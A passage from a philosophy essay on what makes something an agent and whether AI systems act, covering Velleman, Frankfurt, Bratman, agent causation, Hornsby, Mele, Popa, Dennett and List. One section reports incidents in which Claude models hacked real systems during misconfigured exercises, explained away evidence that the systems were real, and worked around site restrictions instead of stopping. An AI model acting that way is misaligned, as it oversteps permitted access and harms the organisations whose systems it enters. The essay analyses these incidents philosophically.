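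If the second premise is false, the agent hasn't disappeared in Melden's sense. But Velleman's 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?* raises a different problem, which doesn't depend on that premise. Velleman accepts that only events and states cause things and that an agent's contribution must consist of some of them, but he thinks the standard story includes the wrong ones.

Velleman starts from cases in which people feel estranged from what they do. An addict injects heroin while wishing that she could resist. A man snaps at a colleague and says afterwards that it was his resentment speaking, not him. In both cases a desire and a belief cause the behaviour without a fit of nerves or other accident intervening, so the standard story is true of them. Yet Velleman thinks these people don't fully take part in what they do. A person could disown any of the motives in the standard story,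 so she can't count as taking part in her behaviour just because such motives caused it. Something else must be present when she acts wholeheartedly.

### Which state could stand in for the agent

Frankfurt had already suggested in 1971 what might be missing. He contrasted three addicts who have the same craving and take the same drug. One wants the drug but also wants this desire not to move her to act. Another is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which of her desires moves her to act. On his view, the willing addict identifies with her craving because she wants it to move her, which is a second-order desire, or a desire about her desires. The unwilling addict wants it not to move her, so it seems to her an outside force.

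Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that second-order desires are only more desires and have no special authority. A woman whose parents taught her to be ashamed of ambition may want her ambition not to move her. Later she may come to see the shame as her parents' and not her own. If identifying with the shame required a third-order desire, she could disown that too, and so on with no natural end. This resembles the regress of inner directors, with desires in place of directors. Watson also mentions the citizens of *Brave New World*, who could have perfectly harmonious desires at every level because the state had conditioned them. He admits that his own alternative, which appeals to what a person values, raises the same worry about where values come from.

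Velleman proposes stopping the regress with a motive that nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a woman steps back from her anger and asks whether to act on it, this desire moves her to ask. If she then asks whether to go along with this desire too, she is looking for a reason to do so, and the same desire is moving her again. When her anger is stronger than her wish to keep the peace, but she sees better reason to keep the peace, the desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its force to the weaker motive, which may then prevail. Velleman concludes that this desire plays the agent's role, because it does what people mean when they say that the agent intervenes and chooses between her motives.

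It is unclear which desire this is supposed to be. A desire to act for some reason or other may be impossible to lose while one remains an agent, but it doesn't favour either anger or peace when there are reasons for both. A desire to act for the best reasons could decide between them, but people can lose it. Somebody in despair may stop caring whether she does what is best and still get up, make tea and answer the door. The argument that nobody can disown the desire and the argument that it chooses between motives therefore fit different desires.

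In his later *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman says that a person can act on a motive without acting for any reason, because being moved is different from responding to something as a justification. He thinks Davidson confused the two. But the desire to act in accordance with reasons is also a motive. If motives in general can move a person without her seeing anything as a justification, Velleman also needs to explain why this one is different.

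If Velleman is right, the controller is a job that one of the mind's own workings does, rather than an inner driver. Someone could in principle build a machine with a part that does this job. The machine would have to treat considerations as reasons, and comparing the lengths of two routes would not be enough. The part can also stop doing its job for a while, as when resentment takes over. In *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, Schapiro (2014) disagrees with Velleman on other points but agrees that people must continually work to realise their agency.

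Bratman agrees that the standard story leaves out self-government, but he doesn't think the missing state has to be one that nobody can disown. He looks to policies that people adopt about their own motives and can later reconsider. A woman might decide that in arguments with her brother she will no longer treat the wish to win as a reason to say anything, even if she still has the wish. Bratman holds that such self-governing policies have the authority to establish where a person stands because they help to connect what she does today with what she decided last year and will do next month.

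Bratman's account explains authority better than Frankfurt's, since a policy gets its standing from the role it plays over the years rather than from being a desire about a desire. A policy can still come to feel alien. Someone who has always refused help may suddenly recognize the rule as her father's. Bratman can reply that a policy loses its authority when it conflicts with her other policies, but Watson's worry about conditioning remains, because a thorough enough upbringing could instill a whole set of policies that fit together. On Bratman's account, the controller is a lifetime of plans rather than any single state, so a system with no lasting plans of its own could still act without being able to govern itself.

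### Agents as causes in their own right

Defenders of agent causation think that no combination of states is enough for there to be an agent, because when a person causes something, more is involved than events in her causing it. Roderick Chisholm, who revived the view in the 1960s, illustrated it with Aristotle's remark that a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff, and the staff moves a stone. Chisholm knew that events in the muscles and brain come between the man and the movement of his hand. But he thought that somewhere in the series there must be an event that the man causes, and that no earlier event makes him cause it.

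Some philosophers describe such agents as unmoved movers. In *Agent causation*, Timothy O'Connor prefers "not wholly moved movers", which allows reasons to influence people without fully determining what they do. He argues that this kind of causation is consistent with what scientists have learned so far about nature.

Davidson posed a dilemma for the view that agents cause their actions. A person can move her finger without first doing something else to make it move. Her causing this action might be a separate, earlier event. If that event is also an action, then she did do something else first. If it isn't an action, then her action is supposed to be explained by something she didn't do. But if her causing the action isn't a separate event, "she caused her action" adds nothing to "she acted".

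Maria Alvarez and John Hyman avoid the dilemma by denying that agents cause their actions. On their view, the woman causes her finger's motion, and her action is her causing that motion. This seems right as a description of acting, but it does not answer Davidson's complaint. When a brick breaks a window, we can explain further how it did so by describing the brick's movement and the laws that connect such movements with breaking glass. A defender of agent causation has no similar account of how the person makes her finger move.

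The timing of an action is another difficulty. The British philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out that a person exists before, during and after her action, so her existence alone can't explain why her finger moved at noon and not at eleven. Buddhists had raised much the same problem about an unchanging self that was supposed to cause each breath. O'Connor can answer that the woman's reasons changed at noon. But the more of the timing her reasons explain, the less is left for her to explain as a separate cause.

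An agent-cause need not be a soul. Helen Steward argues in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that the agent is a whole animal, which settles how its body will move at the time it acts. On her view, many animals besides humans do this, and they couldn't if earlier events had already fixed all their movements. The controller is then the whole animal, which has a power its parts lack. A computer whose program and input fix every output would presumably lack this power too. Adding a random number generator wouldn't supply it, because when a component produces a random event, the machine as a whole hasn't settled anything.

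Agent causation also helps little with the cases that troubled Velleman. Either the unwilling addict causes her injection or only her craving does, but the two possibilities may look the same to an observer and even to her. Someone who believes in agent causation for other reasons can accept that one of the two is true. But the theory doesn't offer a way to find out which people, let alone which machines, are causing their own behaviour.

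### The whole being that acts

Jennifer Hornsby thinks it is a mistake to look for an agent among inner causes. In *Agency and Actions* (2004), she argues against the assumption that an explanation of what someone did is an explanation of why an event occurred. A woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil his show by slipping a sleeping tablet into the lead performer's drink, or by not turning up. "She did it because she wanted revenge" explains both equally well, but in the second case there is no bodily movement that her desire could have caused. The same is true of someone who decides against a chocolate or lets the telephone ring.

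Davidson counted standing still as a bodily movement, which may cover the person who holds back from the chocolate. The idea is harder to apply to the woman who stays away from the theatre, because she could be asleep, on a train or at the cinema, and none of these is the event of her spoiling the show. A causal theorist could instead say that her desire explains the fact that she wasn't there. This reply looks workable, although it gives up the simple picture in which one item inside a person acts on another.

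Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* responds to Velleman with the example of Jane, who receives a complete account of the nerve impulses that occur when somebody moves an arm. The account never mentions an organism, so Jane could understand how an arm comes to rise and still not find anyone raising it. Hornsby thinks that adding a special mental state to the account, as Velleman does, can't help Jane, because agents are "full-sized human beings" and a mental state is at most something true of a human being.

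Hornsby also finds it odd that the standard story should work for addicts and people in a rage but fail for everyone else. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper on the way to the bus isn't expressing deep values or taking a stand on her motives. Still, there is nothing wrong with her agency, and explaining it doesn't require an extra state. In Hornsby's view, people fall short of an ideal agent in many ways, such as lacking self-control or self-knowledge, and no single missing ingredient accounts for all of them.

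Hornsby replaces the standard story with a deliberately modest account. A person raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it, her arm rises because she tries, and in trying she exercises her capacity to raise it. This deals with the interfering neuroscientist, who pre-empts the capacity. It is also circular, as Hornsby admits, because it explains raising an arm by the capacity to raise an arm. The circularity does little harm when the account is applied to human beings, since everyone already agrees that they can raise their arms, but it is a serious limitation when the account is applied to machines. Someone who doubts that a driverless taxi acts will also doubt that it has capacities to act, and Hornsby's account gives them no independent way to check.

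Mele keeps the causal theory and still reaches a similar view of the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, he objects that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these. To say that a desire plays the agent's role is at best a metaphor. The human agent is just a human being who acts. Mele also rejects Velleman's inference that someone who disowns a motive doesn't take part in the action it causes. The unwilling addict finds her dealer, pays him and prepares the needle, so she does take part, though in a defective way.

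This seems the best answer to Velleman's version of the disappearing agent problem. Velleman has identified a real difference between acting wholeheartedly and acting against oneself, and his proposal or Bratman's may well explain it. But a theory of action doesn't also have to be a theory of acting well. If Mele is right, the whole being is the agent even when it isn't wholeheartedly behind what it does, and there is no need to look for a further controller.

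Mele's reply still requires an agent to have beliefs, desires or intentions that cause its behaviour in the right way. Being a complete system is not enough, since a thermostat is one too. The dispute about machines therefore moves from whether something directs these states to whether the machine has them.

### A friendship broken off

Velleman's example shows how the accounts apply to a single case. A man arranges to meet an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. As they talk, the friend's casual remarks provoke him, his answers get sharper, and they part in anger. Thinking about it later, he realises that old grievances had led him over the previous weeks to decide, without being aware of it, to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his words sharper.

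On the causal theory, he probably ended the friendship on purpose. His grievances and his beliefs about what would hurt caused the decision, and the decision caused the remarks. Nothing like the climber's nerves intervened, and he fitted each reply to what his friend had just said. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe will object that people know what they are doing when they do it intentionally. Davidson disagreed, pointing out that a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding, provided he knows what he is doing under some description. The man in the quarrel met that condition, because he knew he was answering back. But he didn't know he was trying to end the friendship, whereas the copyist knows he is trying to make copies, so the comparison only partly supports Davidson.

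Frankfurt would ask whether the man wanted his resentment to move him. He could hardly have had a desire about a motive he hadn't noticed, so during the quarrel he neither identified with it nor resisted it. He might decide a week later that he is glad the friendship is over. That would show his attitude at that point, but it is hard to see how it could change whether he took part during the quarrel.

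Velleman thinks the decision formed in the man without his making it. The man's grievances led to it without his awareness, so his desire to act in accordance with reasons played no part in the decision. Bratman would look at the man's policies. If he had long tried not to let old slights count against his friends, the quarrel went against that policy, and he was not governing himself when he quarreled. A believer in agent causation would say that he caused his words, but the story doesn't show whether he, or only his resentment, caused the decision behind them.

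Hornsby would say that the man ended the friendship and that resentment explains why. The resentment was his own, even if he knew little about it, and the explanation is about him. Mele would add that he took part in the quarrel without understanding what he was doing, which is a defect in how he acted.

The friend's position supports Hornsby and Mele. If the man rang the next day to say that his resentment had been speaking and he had not been involved, the friend could fairly reply that the man had been sitting across the table from him. Velleman can still explain why the man might honestly say he never decided to end the friendship, and why the friend, if he believed this, might agree to meet again.

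## The view that people are the drivers and machines their tools

Many people think a driverless taxi drives only in the sense that a hammer builds a house. On this view, the taxi's goals come from the people who design, instruct and use it, so whatever it does is really something they do with it. Someone who takes this view needn't believe in a soul. They can accept the causal theory of action as an account of people and hold that the beliefs and desires that explain a machine's behaviour belong to its makers and users.

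### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerating its powers, writing that it could not originate anything but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

Lovelace expected the engine to outperform people. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the moon's motion, but their published results agreed exactly on only 101 of them and disagreed about whether 14 were positive or negative. She thought the engine would eliminate such calculation errors. It could also evaluate formulas that nobody had worked out, and switch to different operations when a specified condition arose. Her remark was about where the engine's tasks and methods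 came from, so better answers would not have changed her mind.

The computer pioneer Alan Turing (1950) thought that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to credit the engine with originality, but did not prove that machines must lack it. Some critics said that a machine could never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't simply grow out of what they were taught. Others said that a machine could never surprise people, but Turing reported that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He thought his critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Nobody does, so merely working out consequences can produce something new.

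Turing also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, needed little of that education. Chai and Railton describe how it reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, made entirely novel moves, and improved as its developers removed human input. Nobody knew how to order it to make those moves, but its developers did order it to learn, and the rules of each game defined winning. Lovelace's remark is therefore most plausible as a claim about goals, since AlphaZero found its own way to win at chess but never had to decide whether chess was worth playing.

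### Popa's argument from human goals

The philosopher Elena Popa develops that claim into a theory in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She thinks an AI system differs from a hammer, whose purpose is clear from its shape. A system that learns can adapt to its surroundings and set sub-goals, and the causal chain from its design to its behaviour is long and partly unintelligible. She therefore grants such systems minimal agency, a concept she takes from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. A minimal agent is distinct from its environment and acts in it by itself, according to some goal or norm.

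Popa argues that an AI system's goals belong to the people whose problem it is supposed to solve, whereas an animal's goals of surviving and reproducing belong to it as a living thing, even if it cannot represent them. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and, when the signs are ambiguous, overestimates the risk that the user will harm herself. The software may have learned on its own which signs to treat as warnings, but overestimating the risk makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

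Popa's argument about responsibility runs roughly as follows:

1. People set the goals that an AI system pursues, and any goals the system sets are sub-goals that serve these.
2. Moral responsibility belongs to those who set the goals.
3. Therefore people are morally responsible for what an AI system does, and the system is not.

Popa offers this partly as an answer to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't predict or control each thing they do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers, and there may be nobody else to blame. Popa considers a Mars rover that learns new ways of exploring and falls into a hole, and a robot toy that learns to race around a flat and injures a child. The rover's fall defeats its purpose. The toy serves its purpose of entertaining but violates a safety standard that its makers should have built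 in. In both cases, people can see what was wrong with the design without tracing every step of the machine's learning.

This is a sensible way to decide who should improve the machine. It does less to close the responsibility gap, because Popa agrees with Matthias that people don't deserve blame for what they could not fully control. She spreads responsibility among the designers and the institutions that approve such machines. If they all took reasonable care and the toy still hurt the child, there may be nobody to blame.

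The second premise is also doubtful. A soldier who shoots prisoners on his commander's orders did not set the goal, but he is responsible because he could have seen that it was wrong and refused. The mental health software can do neither, which seems a better reason for not blaming it than that its goal came from someone else. This reason wouldn't apply to a machine that could understand and reject what its makers wanted.

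### Operating, delegating and designing

People can influence a machine's behaviour in different ways. Someone who flies a drone by remote control operates it. Popa remarks that nobody would attribute agency to a robot under remote control, even if it performs some sequences by itself. Someone who gives a driverless taxi an address delegates a task to it. The engineers who trained the taxi to leave room for cyclists designed it, and may know nothing about this journey.

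Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the path of a driverless taxi, and the taxi brakes and pulls to one side. The passenger is reading and the engineers are asleep. The passenger intended to get to the station, and the engineers intended their taxis to avoid cyclists, but nobody intended this particular manoeuvre, and only the taxi was in a position to choose it.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio hold that the designer, the user and the system have agency together, and Popa accepts this description. The system contributes causal agency, meaning that it produces effects, but only the people contribute intentional agency. One of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples is Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, but it would be absurd to accuse the cars of fraud. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness"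 for talking about AI systems as if no people were involved in what the systems do.

On this account, the taxi's swerve is an event that people brought about by designing the taxi and summoning it. The passenger can truly say that she went to the station by taxi, and the swerve was part of how she got there. But she could say the same if a human had been at the wheel, and that driver would have swerved on purpose. Her action can therefore include what somebody else does along the way, so the fact that people use a machine doesn't show that the machine isn't acting too.

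### Who the law counts as the driver

Lawmakers need to know who is driving, because traffic laws and safety standards give drivers duties. US federal safety standards defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls. Google, which was developing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, how the standards would apply. The agency replied in February 2016 that if no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving", so it would treat the self-driving system as the driver.

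The letter interpreted rules about equipment and did not by itself make the car legal. For example, one standard required a brake that the driver worked by foot, which software could not do even if it counted as the driver. The agency had to change some of its rules, and in 2022 it amended its crash-protection standards to cover vehicles without manual controls.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the driver's duties to people and companies. While an authorised car is driving itself, a person in the driving seat may be only a "user-in-charge", who generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company named in the car's authorisation is responsible for how it drives. If a taxi has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. In 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

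In the American letter, the software is the driver, while in the British Act a company answers for the driving. The two could apply to identical taxis, and we learn nothing new about what a taxi is from either. The American officials were working out which equipment rules made sense for a car without a steering wheel, and Parliament wanted somebody a regulator could fine or suspend. Courts have also long made employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, and nobody infers from this that the employees don't act.

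Tollon, in *Artificial Systems*, would bring the legal and philosophical questions closer together. He argues that people ascribe agency, rather than discover it, because they want to know whether someone is responsible, so he thinks they should ask what reasons they have for wanting to treat AI systems as agents. This fits the law well, but it doesn't fit a two-year-old who throws a cup on purpose, whom people regard as acting although they don't hold her responsible. Parliament could also transfer responsibility for driverless taxis from one company to another without changing how the taxis behave around cyclists.

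### When a borrowed goal becomes one's own

The main argument for the tool view is that a machine isn't an agent because its goals come from other people. As it stands, this argument implies that a human taxi driver isn't an agent either, because the driver's goals also have outside sources.

Even someone with no projects of her own can act. A small girl who does whatever her older sister says may carry a cup upstairs only because her sister told her to. She carries it on purpose, and if she drops it, she has failed at something she was trying to do. Taking her goals from her sister makes her less independent, but carrying the cup is still something she does. Cossette-Lefebvre's requirement that agents pursue their own ends therefore looks more like a requirement for autonomy than for agency, unless doing as her sister says counts as one of the girl's own ends. If it does, it needs explaining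 why doing as the passenger says can't be one of the taxi's own ends.

One explanation might be that people can make a goal their own after someone else gives it to them. For example, a nurse may at first get patients walking soon after surgery because her hospital requires it. Ten years later, she may care about it for its own sake and would keep doing it if the hospital dropped the rule.

She might show this by adding goals that nobody gave her, such as learning enough Polish to encourage her Polish patients. AI systems also add goals, but according to both Popa and Chai and Railton these are sub-goals. A taxi that changes lanes to prepare for a turn does so to reach the station. Doing something that serves no human request is not enough either, because nobody would say that a taxi had adopted a goal of its own if a fault made it circle the same fountain every Tuesday.

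A nurse might refuse an instruction, such as one to discharge a patient who can't yet stand. Language models also refuse requests, such as one to help plan a burglary, but their developers have usually trained them to do so. One can therefore argue that the developers have overruled the user and that a person is still the driver. The nurse's parents could similarly say that they raised her to stand up to bullies. People still credit her with refusing, presumably because she could also have come to reject what her parents taught her.

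Revising a goal therefore seems to matter more than adding or refusing one. Chai and Railton say that natural agents, including people, form and change their end goals as well as their plans. Built-in responses take less thought and work well in familiar conditions, but they make an agent less able to adapt when conditions change. Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside the agent.

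A heating system that lowers its target temperature at eleven every night revises its goal only in a trivial sense, because it is following a timetable. A nurse can revise her goal in response to reasons, as she would if she came to think that a dying patient's comfort mattered more than his recovery. If she stopped encouraging early walking because she learned that it slowed recovery, she would be changing only her means.

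People also acquire the standards they use to judge their goals, and they never set all of those standards aside to choose them afresh. A realistic requirement for owning a goal is that a being can use some of its standards to criticise others and change its goals as a result. People meet this requirement to different degrees, and it doesn't exclude machines in principle. A driverless taxi fails it if it can reconsider its route but not its aim of reaching the address. Philosophers who emphasise biology would also require that goals grow out of the needs of a body that has to keep itself alive.

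### Acting through another agent

Philosophers of action take a different approach to the question of whose action it is when one agent carries out its plans through another. If a neuroscientist reads a man's intention to raise his arm and then raises it for him, most of them agree that the man hasn't raised it. Andrei Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) explains this with a theory on which an agent acts intentionally when it forms an intention in response to reasons and then guides what happens until it has carried the intention out. The man formed the intention, but the neuroscientist guided the arm's movement.

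Some intermediaries leave a person's actions his own. Buckareff imagines a man with brain damage who can make decisions again thanks to an implant that does the work of the missing tissue. The implant has no intentions and is part of the system that makes up the man, so the decisions are his. If a surgeon had instead programmed a device to step in only when the man's intentions suited the surgeon, the surgeon would be controlling the man by proxy, even though the device is not an agent.

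A driverless taxi could be the passenger's aid, somewhat like the implant, in which case all the intentional action in the journey belongs to people. It could also be more like a chauffeur, in which case the passenger is still travelling to the station on purpose, but the steering is the taxi's action. Buckareff's theory describes both arrangements clearly, but we would need to know whether the taxi has intentions before we could tell which one applies.

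The theory is more useful for asking whether a designer's intentions would prevent a machine from acting if it did have intentions of its own. Buckareff is responding to a famous argument by Derk Pereboom about Professor Plum, who decides to murder Ms White for selfish reasons. Pereboom tells the story in four versions:

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes him reason more selfishly and ensures that he decides to kill her.
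- Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere later.
- Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
- Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens.

Pereboom sees no relevant difference between one version and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them. Buckareff thinks the button makes a large difference, because Plum doesn't decide intentionally when the neuroscientists steer his deliberation, whereas the ordinary Plum does. Buckareff mostly leaves aside the programmed Plum and the Plum whose community trained him, but suggests that if they lack anything, it is freedom, not the ability to act intentionally.

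A machine that people design and then leave to work is much more like the programmed Plum than the Plum with the button. The taxi's engineers shaped its dispositions months ago and aren't guiding it when it swerves. If the programmed Plum murders Ms White intentionally, then a being can act on goals that someone else installed. But Plum is a human being with beliefs and desires, and the comparison can't show that a taxi has any. It shows only that the origin of the taxi's goals wouldn't prevent it from acting.

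Defenders of the tool view could reply that machines carry out their makers' plans. Buckareff notes that several philosophers distinguish the programmed Plum from an ordinary person because Plum is carrying out his makers' plan. A calculator that divides 84 by 3 and displays 28 is also doing what its makers planned. The reply is much less convincing when a machine does something its makers neither planned nor wanted.

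### Things that nobody asked a model to do

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and the connection was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

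The models never left the exercises to pursue another project, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. One model called off its attack once it recognised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original decision to stop is weak evidence that it was refusing a goal.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which followed in October, describes less serious behaviour with minimal effects on the outside world. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of it was persistence: when a model couldn't finish a task within its instructions, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.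 According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify those affected and deal with such incidents. Like Popa, the officials looked for the responsible party among people and companies.

A car's brake failure is also unwanted, but it isn't an action and doesn't help the car get anywhere. These workarounds, by contrast, helped the models make progress on their tasks. The users had not chosen these means, and the developers did not want the models to use them, so it is hard to maintain that everything a machine does carries out the intentions of its makers and users. A supporter of the tool view can still say that people supplied the task and chose to run the model, which is true and probably enough to make them responsible.

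There is much less reason to think that the models had final goals of their own. In each of the September incidents, the model was ultimately trying to complete an exercise that someone had set. The models' persistence did not come from the exercises, but it was a tendency in how they pursued tasks rather than a further goal. Anthropic found no other goals, but this is only moderately strong evidence that there were none. Its investigators relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, which they acknowledge can be incomplete, and METR, an independent organisation, had yet to carry out its own investigation.

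A sales assistant who breaks a company rule to meet her manager's target has chosen the means but not the target, and nobody doubts that she acted. The models also chose means in some sense, but it is harder to say whether they did so for reasons of their own. In one of the October cases, according to Search Engine Journal, a model instructed to stop before submitting a form mistakenly submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. If the model really had this expectation, it may have submitted the form unintentionally by doing something else intentionally, like the woman who alerted the burglar by turning on her light. If it had no expectations at all, it made no mistake, and the submission was just something that happened.

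## The view that the right organisation is enough for agency

Functionalists and their allies think a system needs only the right organisation to expect something. It must have internal states that track how things are, other states that set goals, and behaviour that depends sensibly on both. On this view, a language model organised this way could submit a form too early because it really expected another confirmation page. If they are right, agency doesn't require a driver, either inside the machine or outside it.

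### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways somebody playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. The first, which Dennett called the physical stance, is to trace the electricity through the computer's circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The second, the design stance, is to work through the program's instructions and assume that the machine will carry them out properly. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they rely on it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. But Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player's best hope was the third, the intentional stance, which is to work out what a rational opponent would do, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning.

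An observer who takes the intentional stance treats something as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants best. Dennett argued that even psychologists who avoid all talk of beliefs rely on this method. Suppose one of them trains a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had only connected a signal with a set of movements, the mouse would jab its nose into empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will expect it to take a fifth step.

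In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it is useful to treat a chess computer as if it had beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that to be a believer in the fullest sense is just to behave in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many situations.

On this view, an agent needs no inner driver, because its beliefs and goals belong to the whole system and no part has to hold them on its behalf. A scientist who says that one part of the brain sends a command to another has assumed that the receiving part can understand commands. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence. The scientist repays the loan by breaking the receiving part down into simpler ones, as Dennett did to stop the regress of inner directors. Until then, the theory is unfinished because it still contains an unexplained commander.

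In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) gave up his earlier picture of the mind as a committee with clear reporting lines. He had come to think that brain cells compete for energy and influence, which is even further from the idea of somebody in charge. This competition also gave him a reason to think that brains differ from computers, whose circuits get all the power they need without competing for it.

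### Three conditions for free will

A remotely controlled robot poses a problem for Dennett's definition of a believer. Suppose an operator in the next room steers a humanoid robot so that people can predict its movements by treating it as somebody who wants to tidy up. Their predictions succeed, but the beliefs and wishes behind the movements are the operator's. Dennett could answer that the believer is the robot and the operator together. Still, the example suggests that treating something as an agent can predict its behaviour even when it isn't one.

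List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, avoids this problem by treating a good intentional explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, rather than as what makes it one. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and they take it to be a real feature of the world. List departs from Dennett because defining agency by successful interpretation seems to make it depend on the observer, whereas he thinks a system's capacities are real whether or not anybody interprets it. The evidence for agency is strongest when no other kind of explanation works.

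List is writing about free will, which demands more than agency. He holds that a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

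A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, unlike a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp. Only intentional agency is part of the ordinary idea of an agent, but the other two conditions are closely connected with it. List argues that an intentional explanation describes an agent as having several options, evaluating them against its goals and choosing one on that basis. For example, a political scientist who explains why a woman voted for one party assumes that she could have voted for another. Causal control resembles the causal theory of action's requirement that an agent's mental states cause its behaviour in the right way.

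List makes that requirement more precise with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

1. Without that mental state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With the same mental state in other, similar circumstances, the person would still have performed it.

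Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. She would have kept her arm down if she had not intended to vote yes, and she would still have raised it if she had formed the same intention in a different chair. Her intention is therefore a difference-making cause. The exact state of all her neurons is not a difference-making cause, even if it was enough to produce the movement, because she would still have raised her arm if a few neurons had been firing differently.

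Philosophers also call such a cause a control variable, meaning a factor that someone can change to alter an outcome systematically. A radio's volume setting is a control variable for loudness, but the position of one electron in the wiring is not. List points out that people can usually influence one another more through information and motives than by interfering directly with the brain. A colleague who wants to change the committee member's vote would do better to offer her an argument than to adjust her neurons.

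The test partly explains why Davidson's climber, who was so unnerved by his wish to drop his companion that he lost his grip, did not let go on purpose. On another day he might have had the same wish and held on, so the wish was not a difference-making cause of his losing his grip. But a more nervous man might lose his grip whenever he had such a wish. His wish would pass both parts of the test, even though he still would not have let go on purpose. The test can therefore identify the states that control behaviour, but it does not fully settle when they do so in the right way.

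None of the three conditions requires an inner driver. If free will required a homunculus, a little person inside who makes the decisions, AI systems would probably lack free will, but List argues that humans would lack it too. He quotes Dennett's description of a person as about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. Anyone who accepts that people act even though their parts are mindless can't cite a machine's mindless parts as proof that it doesn't act. Believers in a soul will reject the premise that people have no extra ingredient. For everyone else this is a good argument, though it shows only that mechanical parts don't rule out agency.

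List doesn't think an AI system needs to act unprompted to be an agent. Many systems do nothing until somebody prompts them, but a hibernating animal also does nothing for months and is an agent when it wakes. He leaves open whether any current system has free will, partly because whether such systems have stable beliefs is an empirical question.

### Profiles, scales and types

List allows that agency can be rich or narrow, and Chai and Railton try to describe how it varies. The seven capacities they propose belong together because each helps the others. They call the set a connected functional kind, meaning that a system with these capacities can coordinate them to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. For example, a system learns by comparing what it expected with what happened, and it needs a goal and some representation of its situation to expect one behaviour to turn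 out better than another. A grain of sand might drift along the same path as a sponge larva, but only the larva uses information to get somewhere.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. These overlap with the seven capacities. Efficacy means affecting the world without help from others. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack it although they score highly on the other dimensions. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to do it.

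*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) makes the clearest case for a scale of agency. Longin argues that no existing AI system is an agent if agents must have beliefs, desires and intentions that arise within them. Under a looser standard, where an agent need only be distinct from its surroundings, act on them and follow some goal, every AI system is an agent. Neither standard distinguishes a program that analyses medical data from a humanoid robot. Longin makes these standards the two ends of a scale and adds a middle level for systems with a minimal theory of mind. Such a system can keep track of others' goals, and of where they last encountered an object, without representing their beliefs as such. Psychologists have used this idea to explain how young children pass tests that seem to require an understanding of false beliefs. Longin thought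 that few AI systems would reach this level.

The middle level is the least convincing part of the proposal. Keeping track of what others want is a social skill, and a solitary animal could be very good at getting what it wants without that skill. Chai and Railton more plausibly treat understanding other minds as one of the additions that make agency more sophisticated.

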